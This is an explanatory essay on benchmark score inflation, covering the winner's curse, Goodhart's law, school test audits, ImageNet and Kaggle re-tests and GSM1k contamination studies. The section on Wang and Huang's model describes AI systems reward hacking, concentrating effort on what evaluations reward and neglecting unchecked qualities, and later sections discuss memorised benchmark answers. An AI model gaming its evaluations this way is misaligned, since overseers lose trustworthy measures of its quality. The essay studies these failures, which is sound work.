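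Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Their snapshot has 173 models, two of them tied for the lead at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the models on that sample, and measured how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 samples, then scaled it down because smaller samples involve more luck.

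The leaders' scores came out about 0.9 points too high. That correction is small, but so are the leads on this benchmark. Of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025, 7 were smaller than 0.9 points. When Xu and colleagues looked at which model won each sample, the two leaders each had about a 30% chance of coming first, and the third-place model had a 26% chance. The researchers could not clearly separate the top 13 models.

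The correction would be larger if each model's luck were independent. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the best of 13 equally good models with independent luck would score about 3 points too high. The models here differ somewhat in quality, and they probably also pass and fail many of the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all their scores.

As a check, Xu and colleagues picked winners using half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The uncorrected error is well above 0.9 partly because half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one. Since both halves come from the same benchmark, the check covers only luck in the tasks, not memorised answers or a biased grader. Luck affects private benchmarks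 too, so a leader will probably lose some of its lead when re-measured even if no developer has seen the questions.

### When every score is too high

A ranking can also stay the same when gaming has inflated the scores, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Suppose three models would score 60, 55 and 50 without leaked questions, but score 72, 67 and 62 on a benchmark whose questions have leaked to every developer. A new test with fresh questions and no noise puts the models in the same order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 1, even though all three original scores are 12 points too high. Because the inflation is the same for every model, comparing the rankings can't detect it.

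This does no harm if the only question is which model to use, but it matters when someone compares models with a fixed standard. If skilled people score 65, two of the three models appear to beat them, though none does. It also matters for claims about progress, because leaked questions can make each new generation of models score higher than the last.

To detect inflation that raises all models' scores equally, an evaluator has to compare scores rather than rankings, which requires new questions as difficult as the originals. When researchers re-tested ImageNet models on new images, for example, accuracy fell but the order of the models changed little, and it was hard to rule out that the new images were harder.

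The ranking can stay correct even when the inflation is uneven. If the same three models gained 15, 10 and 5 points, they would score 75, 65 and 55. Their order would be the same, but the gaps between neighbouring models would be 10 points instead of 5. This could happen if the developers with the best models also put the most effort into benchmarks.

Scores alone also can't show which model gained most from gaming. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, studied this problem in American health insurers, which receive more public money if they report more diagnoses. In their example, 5% of one insurer's customers have a condition, but it reports 10%. Another insurer has sicker customers, 12% of whom have the condition, and it reports 14%. The first insurer exaggerates more, even though the second reports a higher rate. Chang and colleagues prove that nobody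 can determine an insurer's willingness to game from its reports without knowing the true rate.

They also prove that the insurers can be ranked by willingness to game if one can estimate what each would have reported about the same customers. This requires the strong assumptions that the insurers face the same payments and similar costs of cheating, and that the records include every relevant difference between their customers. For benchmarks, a comparable situation would be two developers preparing the same starting model for the same test, which rarely happens.

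### Telling gaming from improvement

Some reversals are too large and consistent to be luck, yet involve no gaming. Suppose model A passes more of a coding benchmark's tests than model B, but experienced programmers would rather accept B's code into their own projects. A's developer may have tuned it to the tests, or A may write correct code that is hard to read, in which case both rankings are accurate, but for different qualities. Testing on more tasks would make both rankings more certain but wouldn't show which explanation is correct. It helps if the evaluator has said in advance which quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Otherwise, they may be tempted to treat whichever metric gives the more surprising result as the true one.

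Even when everyone agrees on the target quality, it can be hard to say whether a model has improved. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, discuss a company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants find out and contribute more. They have improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but they are gaming the screening if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. In both cases, contributions and skill are correlated before applicants respond, so that correlation cannot show whether contributing more will make them better engineers.

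Miller and colleagues define improvement as the average change in the target quality that people's responses cause:

$$I = E[\text{quality after responding}] - E[\text{quality before responding}]$$

The rule encourages improvement if $I$ is above zero and gaming otherwise. By this definition, a benchmark encourages improvement even if it leads developers to raise scores by 10 points and quality by only 0.1. Evaluators usually want to know how much of a gain is real, so the size of $I$ matters to them as well as its sign.

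A metric can avoid encouraging gaming even if it measures a symptom of quality rather than a cause. For example, contributions could be purely a symptom of an engineer's skill, but counting them would still encourage people to improve if the easiest way to contribute more is to become a better engineer. Whether a metric encourages gaming depends on how hard it is to raise the score in different ways, as well as on what the metric measures.

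Their main theorem is that anyone who could always find a rule that encourages improvement, whenever one exists, could also work out which variables cause which. That generally can't be determined from passively observed data. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes how later researchers dealt with this problem, either by assuming part of the causal structure or by treating changes in the published rule as a kind of experiment.

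The theorem doesn't rule out classifying a particular gain in a benchmark score, but doing so raises the same causal question. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of competition programming problems and its score on a coding benchmark rises by 10 points. How much of this is improvement depends on how good the model would be at programming without the extra training. The most direct approach is to train two copies, one with the extra problems and one without, and compare them on programming work that looks nothing like a competition. Running a second benchmark on the finished model alone provides much weaker evidence, because nobody knows what the model would have scored without the extra problems.

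### When developers optimise for the second metric

A second metric is most useful while nobody is trying to do well on it. Once developers know it counts, they will train for it and use it to choose between variants, and more gamed leads will pass. In the earlier Bayesian example, a confirmation multiplied the odds that a lead was real by 4.5, because the grader confirmed only 20% of gamed leads. If developers' efforts raise that share to 80%, a confirmation multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

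Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a theoretical model of this kind of pressure, adapted from the economics of employment contracts. An AI system divides limited effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. For each quality $i$, $w_i$ is how much users value it and $r_i$ is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of users' interests. Wang and Huang define a distortion index:

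$$D_i = \lambda \frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1 - \lambda)$$

A quality that the evaluation ignores has $r_i = 0$, so its index is $1 - \lambda$, the lowest possible. The paper proves that such qualities never get more effort than would be best for users, and normally get less.

The model can show what happens when a second metric becomes a target. Suppose users care equally about whether code is correct, clear and easy to maintain, so each $w_i$ is 1. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the share of effort that goes into it. The evaluation has 2 units of reward to give. It can put them all on correctness or split them evenly between correctness and clarity:

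| What the evaluation rewards | Effort on correctness | Effort on clarity | Effort on maintainability | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 82% | 9% | 9% | 1.51 |
| Correctness and clarity | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.67 |
| All three, as users value them | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |

When the evaluation rewards only correctness, a separate clarity test works well as an audit because it exposes the neglect of clarity. Once the evaluation also rewards clarity, the code becomes clearer and total quality rises most of the way to its maximum, but the clarity test no longer works as an audit. Both metrics now give good results while maintainability gets a third of the effort it should, and an evaluator would need a third metric to notice.

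Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse for AI agents that use many tools, because how the tools work together also matters. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. An evaluation whose coverage grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of what could go wrong.

One overall judgement, such as an expert's opinion of the finished work, would be enough if it weighed every quality as users do. In practice, no grader notices everything, and whatever graders overlook has an $r_i$ of zero. Wang and Huang object instead that a single score lets the system improve in only one direction. This isn't convincing, since that direction would be the right one if the weights were right. The model is also too optimistic, because it assumes that all of the system's effort goes into real qualities and none into exploiting the grader's mistakes.

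### What the four variants of Goodhart's law predict

Manheim and Garrabrant's four ways for a proxy to fail lead to different expectations about what a new measurement will show:

| Variant | Expected result of measuring again | When the problem stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Leads shrink towards the average, all by about the same proportion | The new measurement keeps the old luck, as when a new grader marks the same answers |
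| Extremal | The highest scorers drop by more than noise predicts, and the middle of the ranking holds | The new metric breaks down in the same range |
| Causal | Gains from changing the score directly disappear | The change raised both metrics |
| Adversarial | Drops are largest for models whose developers knew the old metric and had a reason to exploit it | The developers also knew the new metric |

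Only the regressional prediction is numerical. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant the easiest to beat, since Bayes' theorem is enough to correct for it. The calculation that reduced a lead of 10 to an expected 6.4 is an example of this correction. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because ordinary scores provide little evidence about what happens far outside their range.

Extremal failure is worse when the proxy makes very large errors more often. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, with long tails favouring the strong form. With normal noise, a higher score always means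 higher expected quality. If huge errors are more common than hugely better models, a lead of 30 points can be less believable than a lead of 10, and the top model may fall back to the average when re-measured.

In the causal variant, two tests can agree less even as each becomes a better measure of knowledge. In the example of the teacher who trains pupils in test-taking skills, Manheim and Garrabrant expect the correlation between the two tests to fall. Suppose each test score is the sum of knowledge (variance 4), test-taking skill (variance 4) and noise (variance 2). The tests share knowledge and skill, so they correlate at 8/10 = 0.8. If the training brings every pupil to the same level of skill, the tests share only differences in knowledge, and their correlation drops to 4/6 = 0.67. But each test's correlation with knowledge rises from 0.63 to 0.82, because differences in skill no longer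 affect the scores. The same could happen to AI benchmarks if every developer taught its models to follow the required answer format. All the scores would go up and the benchmarks would agree less about the ranking, but each ranking would be more accurate.

The adversarial variant has the least distinctive pattern. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the category is too broad to be very useful, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe adversaries who work through the other three mechanisms. If one developer deliberately trains on leaked questions and another picks them up by accident in a large collection of web pages, but both models memorise the same answers, both will lose the same number of points on new questions.

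## School examinations checked against a second test

American schools are the longest-studied real-world case of re-measurement. In the 1980s many states and districts made their achievement tests high-stakes, meaning that the results had consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Scores often rose within a few years, and by 1988 almost every state was reporting that its pupils were above average. To find out how much of the gains was real, researchers checked whether the same gains appeared on audit tests with lower stakes.

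Researchers checking school examination results have mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the second test. This federal programme tests samples of pupils across the United States. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more material than an ordinary exam. Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it because it produces no scores for individual pupils or schools.

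Preparation for a high-stakes test often includes coaching, which Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, define as teaching that focuses on details of the test irrelevant to what it is meant to measure. For example, questions about Pythagoras' theorem on a Massachusetts exam generally had whole-number answers, so a preparation book advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who remembers those ratios can answer the questions without understanding the theorem.

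### An old test given again

One large, poor urban district allowed an unusually direct check because it had recently changed tests. It used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a similar one from 1987. In 1990 Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. These are the mathematics results for the median school, in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for the seventh month of third grade:

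| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4.25 | | 3.83 |
| New test | | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The 1986 score on the old test may have been inflated too, so the later fall doesn't show that pupils had become worse at mathematics. A more informative comparison is between the years when each test was unfamiliar, 1987 for the new test and 1990 for the old one. When Koretz and colleagues converted the 1990 result to norms about as recent as the new test's, it came to 3.7, the same as the new test's 1987 result. Little if any of the six-month gain on the new test seems to have carried over to the old one, although grade equivalents from different tests are only roughly comparable. In reading there was little gain to check, since scores on the new test rose by only one month in three years.

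To check whether the pupils just hadn't tried hard on a test that had no consequences, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The results differed from the official scores by no more than one month. Low effort therefore probably explains little of the gap, unless the benefit of recent practice cancelled it. Memorised answers probably explain little of it either, because the pupils did well on fresh questions as long as these resembled the ones they had prepared for. An evaluator who only wrote new questions of the same kind would therefore have missed the problem.

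The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the district's test but included open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. These are harder, so the researchers first gave both tests to pupils in two other districts, where the district's test did not carry high stakes, to find out which scores corresponded. After adjusting for the difference in difficulty, they found that pupils in the original district scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading on the researchers' test than on the district's test.

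*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the district and its tests are unidentified, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check. The researchers had to promise anonymity to get access. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised.

### Kentucky and Texas

Whole states can't easily bring back an old test, but they can compare their results with NAEP. In the 1990s Kentucky promised teachers money for better results on its KIRIS test (Education Week, 1998). Scores rose in every subject, most in reading and mathematics (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*). Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined these gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Kentucky improved substantially more on KIRIS than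 on NAEP, as Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* notes, so at best only part of the improvement carried over. Many Kentucky educators had already attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*).

Koretz and Barron also looked for score inflation inside KIRIS, which reused some questions from year to year. If schools were coaching pupils on old questions, pupils in the schools with the largest gains should have found new questions relatively hard. This pattern appeared modestly in three of four comparisons in mathematics, but not in reading. Koretz and Béguin think the method probably understates the problem, because the new questions resembled the old ones and coaching may have helped with both.

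The second test can also have problems. Kentucky's fourth-graders improved on NAEP reading between 1994 and 1998, but schools had excluded some pupils with disabilities, which could have raised the average. A researcher estimated the effect of these exclusions from similar pupils' scores on the state's reading test. According to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, the gain was as large as first reported, so Kentucky's pupils do seem to have made real progress in reading.

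Texas pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the state also used the results in judging teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on TAAS with gains on the national test, NAEP, in standard deviations. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 in reading on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP, so about two fifths of the gain carried over. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on TAAS, up to 0.49, but only 0.15 on NAEP, and pupils elsewhere in the country improved on NAEP by at least as much. Texas made larger NAEP gains in fourth-grade mathematics, from 0.25 to 0.43, which were well above the national trend but still much smaller than its gains on TAAS.

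The gap between black and white pupils was shrinking quickly on TAAS but growing slightly on NAEP. Schools with many poor and minority pupils may have coached more for TAAS. But some pupils were also getting nearly every TAAS question right, and a test too easy for the strongest pupils makes gaps look smaller even without coaching.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. They correlated the scores of individual pupils, and then the average scores of schools:

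| Pair of tests | Pupils | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mathematics and outside science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and outside mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averaging removes much of the luck in individual scores, so correlations between schools are usually higher than those between pupils. But the correlation between the two mathematics tests fell almost to zero (0.02) when scores were averaged by school. This could happen if schools differed widely in how much they coached. Within a school the better pupils would still score higher, but the school's average would depend mostly on its coaching. The table also fails one of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, because TAAS mathematics correlated more strongly with TAAS reading than with another mathematics test. There were only 20 schools, though, and they were not a representative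 sample. With so few schools, a true correlation as high as 0.45 could easily have produced the observed 0.02.

### Which questions improved in Chicago

In 1996–97 Chicago attached consequences to scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which its schools had used for years. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score to move up, and teachers in schools with very low reading scores risked losing their jobs. Jacob (2002) found in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* that by 2000, mathematics scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than earlier trends and the pupils' backgrounds would have predicted, and reading scores were 0.2 higher. Scores did not rise comparably in other large midwestern cities.

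Chicago's pupils also took a state test, which had no direct consequences for them. The estimate of how much of the gain carried over to it depends on whether earlier trends are taken into account. Over the 1990s as a whole, Chicago improved by roughly similar amounts on both tests, which suggests that nearly all of the gain was general. But the improvement on the state test had started before the new policy, and it did not speed up afterwards in third and sixth grade, though eighth-graders' scores did show some break in the trend. Once Jacob allowed for earlier trends, the policy's estimated effect on the state test was slightly negative, which suggests that none of the extra gain carried over. The second comparison is the better test of the policy, but the state test's earlier trend may include some inflation too. Newspapers had published the state results every year, so before 1996 it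 was arguably the test that schools were trying to do well on.

Jacob then looked at which questions pupils had improved on. Chicago used the same form of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so differences in difficulty between forms couldn't distort the comparison. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. Computation with fractions improved by 5.7 points, while multi-step word problems improved little if at all. The Iowa test has many computation questions, and computation is probably easier to teach, so teachers seem to have concentrated on what would raise scores.

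In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on all types of question, but they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and only 3.6 points on the first fifth. Jacob takes this as a sign that pupils kept up their effort for longer. They also left fewer questions blank, but guessing could explain at most 10% to 15% of the overall gains, and an earlier analysis had put the contribution of cheating much lower. If pupils simply tried harder, the gain doesn't reflect better reading, though the later scores may measure more accurately how well they could already read.

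### The curriculum objection

The main objection to all these comparisons is that two tests never cover quite the same content. If a state wants its schools to teach computation and they do, we should expect a smaller gain on a test with more problem-solving. In Education Next, Jacob argues that a gain can be meaningful without being general. For example, a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful, even if their score on another test doesn't improve.

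Koretz and Béguin answer by distinguishing two kinds of weight. A topic's test weight is how much the score $s$ changes when performance $p_i$ on that topic changes:

$$t_i = \frac{\partial s}{\partial p_i}$$

A topic's inference weight is how much it matters for the conclusion people want to draw from the score. Suppose people care equally about arithmetic, geometry and statistics, but the test is 70% arithmetic and 30% geometry. Teachers move time from statistics to arithmetic, so arithmetic improves by 10 points and statistics gets worse by 10. The score rises by 7 points, although average performance across the three topics hasn't changed. The improvement in arithmetic is real, but as a measure of progress in mathematics, all 7 points are inflation. If the state had announced beforehand that it defined mathematics as 70% arithmetic and 30% geometry, the same 7 points would be real progress.

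Koretz and Béguin call this shift of teaching time "reallocation". Whether it inflates scores depends on what the scores are supposed to show, which is partly a political decision. Coaching students to recognise a question's format is a clearer case of inflation, because hardly anyone thinks that skill is part of mathematics.

In 2001, around the time of the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which required states to test pupils every year, a panel advising NAEP's governing board took the objection so far that it recommended counting any growth on NAEP as confirmation of a state's gains. The panel's reason was that the tests differ in format, difficulty and other ways. By that rule, the small NAEP gain in reading would have confirmed Texas's much larger gain on TAAS. Koretz and Béguin reply that the panel confused the design of the state's test with what the test was meant to measure. If pupils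 do better only in one question format, that is a reason to doubt the gain.

The 1991 study best answers the objection that the two tests cover different content, because the researchers wrote their alternative test to match the district's test and curriculum and still found a gap of 15 percentile points in mathematics. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of TAAS and NAEP in detail. They relied on NAEP's breadth and doubted that reading and mathematics could be so different in Texas. The results of their 20-school study are harder to explain by content, since a difference between two mathematics curricula wouldn't make TAAS mathematics resemble TAAS reading. In Chicago, the pattern across questions points to reallocation in mathematics, but Illinois published no question-level results for its own test, so Jacob couldn't check whether the two tests would agree on similar questions.

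States have often tried to avoid score inflation by writing tests that closely follow their official standards. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that this isn't enough, noting that KIRIS was such a test and had some of the most serious inflation known. Even a test with exactly the right content covers only a sample of the subject, and teachers can neglect whatever it leaves out. Close alignment can also make the questions easier to predict.

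### Audit questions inside the test

When stakes are low, testing a sample of topics is usually enough, because pupils who do well on those topics tend to do well on the others. High stakes can weaken that link, so *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) treats validity evidence gathered under low stakes as inadequate support for using a test to hold schools accountable. Someone has to keep checking the scores after the stakes are in place. NAEP is of limited use for this because it covers only three grades, doesn't run every year and can't show which schools have inflated scores.

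Koretz and Béguin therefore propose putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself. The designers first decide what the scores should show, then compare past versions of the test and commercial preparation materials to find patterns that teachers could exploit. They then write questions that measure the same knowledge without following those patterns. Some questions are sensitive to reallocation because they cover important topics that the test usually omits. Others are sensitive to coaching because they keep the topic but change the style. If every graph on past tests showed a line sloping upwards, an audit question might show one sloping downwards. A question on Pythagoras' theorem might use a triangle whose sides are not all whole numbers.

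Comparing the gains on ordinary and audit questions can reveal inflation. Suppose that before any coaching pupils get 70% of the ordinary questions and 60% of the audit questions right, and that two years later they get 82% and 64%. The initial gap of 10 points only means that the audit questions were harder. Scores then rose by 12 points on the ordinary questions and 4 on the audit questions, and the difference of 8 points suggests inflation. In practice Koretz and Béguin would fit a statistical model of pupils' ability and each question's difficulty, then test whether the ordinary questions had become easier relative to the audit questions.

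This works only if teachers can't predict the audit questions. Otherwise they could coach for those too, and the inflation would go unnoticed, as with any second metric that becomes a target. The designers can rotate several sets of audit questions or give them to only a sample of pupils in the first year.

The designers could also wait a few years to see what teachers coach, which would help them target the audit questions. But then nobody would know how large the gap was before the coaching started. In the example, the designers would see only the final gap of 18 points and couldn't tell that 10 of them were normal. Ordinary methods for putting different years' tests on one scale don't solve this, because they assume that repeated questions stay equally difficult. If coaching has made those questions easier, the methods count the change as better mathematics, and the inflation becomes part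 of the scale.

A late audit can still compare schools. If the gap is 22 points in schools with rapidly rising scores and 14 points elsewhere, the first group has probably coached more, though the total inflation remains unknown. To estimate the total, the designers could give both kinds of question to pupils in a place where the test has no stakes, provided those pupils have had similar teaching and try equally hard on both.

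*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where researchers had already documented inflation. The audit questions often worked as intended, despite severe biases that made inflation harder to detect. Making the whole test unpredictable would be more thorough, but Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical because it would require too many new questions and make different years hard to compare. They expect political resistance even to adding audit questions, because everyone in the system wants scores to rise and an audit can only leave the reported gains unchanged or reduce them. They suggest that auditing may need an independent body with no stake in the results.

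## New questions and changed test conditions under the same scoring rule

Auditing an AI benchmark is in one way easier than auditing a school exam, because auditors can run the same model on the old and new tests on the same day without fatigue or learning affecting the second result. The hard part is writing a new test that is exactly as difficult as the old one.

### ImageNet rebuilt

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on the test images of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. They routinely adjusted their models to do well on those images, so many people suspected that the scores were inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photos uploaded around the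 same time as the originals. They paid workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the photos that showed the right object, and tested a decade's worth of models on 10,000 of them.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which amounts to about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the ranking hardly changed. The leading ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, but the new leader also scored 72.2%. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, came 64th both times. A straight line described the relationship well:

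$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A 10-point lead on the old images therefore became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. Gaming should have shrunk the lead instead, because later models had gone through more rounds of adjustment to the old images and should have lost the most if those adjustments had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just a little harder.

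They offer a simple model of how harder images could produce this pattern. Each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill $s$, and a model is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two models with skills of 1.41 and 0.71, and let $\sigma$ be 1. On a test with a mean difficulty of 0, they score 84% and 69%. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 74% and 56%. Both scores fall, the order stays the same, and the lead grows from 15 points to 18, although neither model was fitted to either test.

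The same calculation makes the evidence against gaming slightly weaker than it looks. Harder images widen leads, so slight extra inflation in the later models' scores could have narrowed those leads again unnoticed. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that inflation of roughly the same size in every model would not show up at all.

To see how much difficulty matters, they built three test sets from the same pool of photos, using different rules about how many workers had to select an image:

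| New ImageNet test set | Average share of workers selecting each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Images selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photos, yet the choice among them changes the average score by 14 points. Image selection doesn't fully explain the original drop, however. Workers selected the old ImageNet images 71% of the time, so by this measure the matched set was no harder than the original. Regression to the mean may be part of the explanation. Some images had votes from only about ten workers, so a few lucky votes could have made an ambiguous photo look clear. Whatever the difference was, people may not notice it. In a small follow-up on CIFAR-10, the new images were not significantly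 harder for humans.

### Kaggle contests

Randomly dividing a single pool of test examples avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, normally does this. Contestants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing the answers or which examples belong to which part. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part. Their scores on the other part stay hidden until the end and decide the winner.

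Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests, looking most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of these, the public and private scores rose together and stayed close. The organisers of the other contest confirmed problems with how they had divided the data.

Inflation should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the researchers also examined the top 10% separately. Two more contests now had substantial gaps. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 examples that all came from the brain recordings of seven people. In the four contests with the most submissions, the gap was about one point at most. The gaps were still larger than luck alone would predict in most of these contests, especially near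 the top, so there may well have been some inflation. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial amount is statistically detectable. (*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) charts the contests with the largest gaps. The outliers here suggest checking how the organisers split the data before blaming the contestants.)

This is good evidence that people don't inflate scores much just by trying many models and keeping the ones that do well. It is weaker evidence about memorisation, because Kaggle contestants never saw the answers, while a language model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and their solutions.

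### Why rankings survived

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study, argues in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that model rankings tend to replicate but scores do not. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet mostly do better on other image datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

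*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), the book announced in the article, addresses the complaint that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, particularly in comparisons with people. The complaint fits the ImageNet result. If a slightly different choice of photos can move every score by 14 points, a claim that models have passed human accuracy by 2 points means little, even if the ranking of the models is sound.

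The ImageNot researchers trained every design on the same data, as was normal in the ImageNet era, when a benchmark came with its own training set. A model's lead therefore had to come mostly from a better design or training method. But developers of language models choose their own training data, often keep it secret, and can include as much material resembling a benchmark as they like. In Hardt's words, a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test". For this reason, and because modern leaderboards combine many different tasks into one ranking, Hardt doesn't expect the old stability to carry over automatically. According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt's overall view is that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

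### New arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A typical one asks how many pages someone writes in a year if they send a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. By mid-2024 the best models were scoring above 95%. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, in the same style without using language models. They scored models' responses with the same program as for GSM8K, which compares the last number in a response with the correct answer.

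The researchers checked the difficulty of the new problems in several ways. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new problems may be slightly easier. A third check used two models whose training data dates from before 2021 and so can't include GSM8K. This check is of limited use, at least for GPT-2, because it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

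Here are the results for some of the more than 60 models, in per cent:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

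Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the Mistral family did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency less strongly. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no sign of it.

Some models changed places in the ranking. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 2.4 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K but 7 points lower on GSM1k. Harder problems alone would not explain this, because they should have about the same effect on two models with similar scores.

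But individual results also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues reran everything with different worked examples and a different answer format. Math-Shepherd's drop was almost the same, at 7.4 points, but Claude 3 Opus now led it on GSM8K too, so their ranking did not reverse. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. A DeepSeek mathematics model went from 18.7% to 76% on GSM8K itself, presumably because the scoring program had been rejecting correct answers in the wrong format. Each gap has a standard error of up to 2 points, and with this many models, the largest drops are probably partly due to chance. A pattern across a whole model family is therefore better evidence than any one model's drop.

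### Was it memorisation?

If a model has seen a text in training, it usually assigns that text a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how probable each openly available model found the GSM8K test problems, adjusting for length, and compared this with how much the model's score fell on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, so models that found the old problems more familiar did tend to lose more. (The paper's abstract calls this figure $r^2$, which would make the correlation 0.6, but the analysis itself gives 0.36 as the correlation.)

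That leaves much unexplained. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, even though the old problems were not especially familiar to it. Its developers had trained it using a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models' scores barely fell, although the old problems were very familiar to them and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data.

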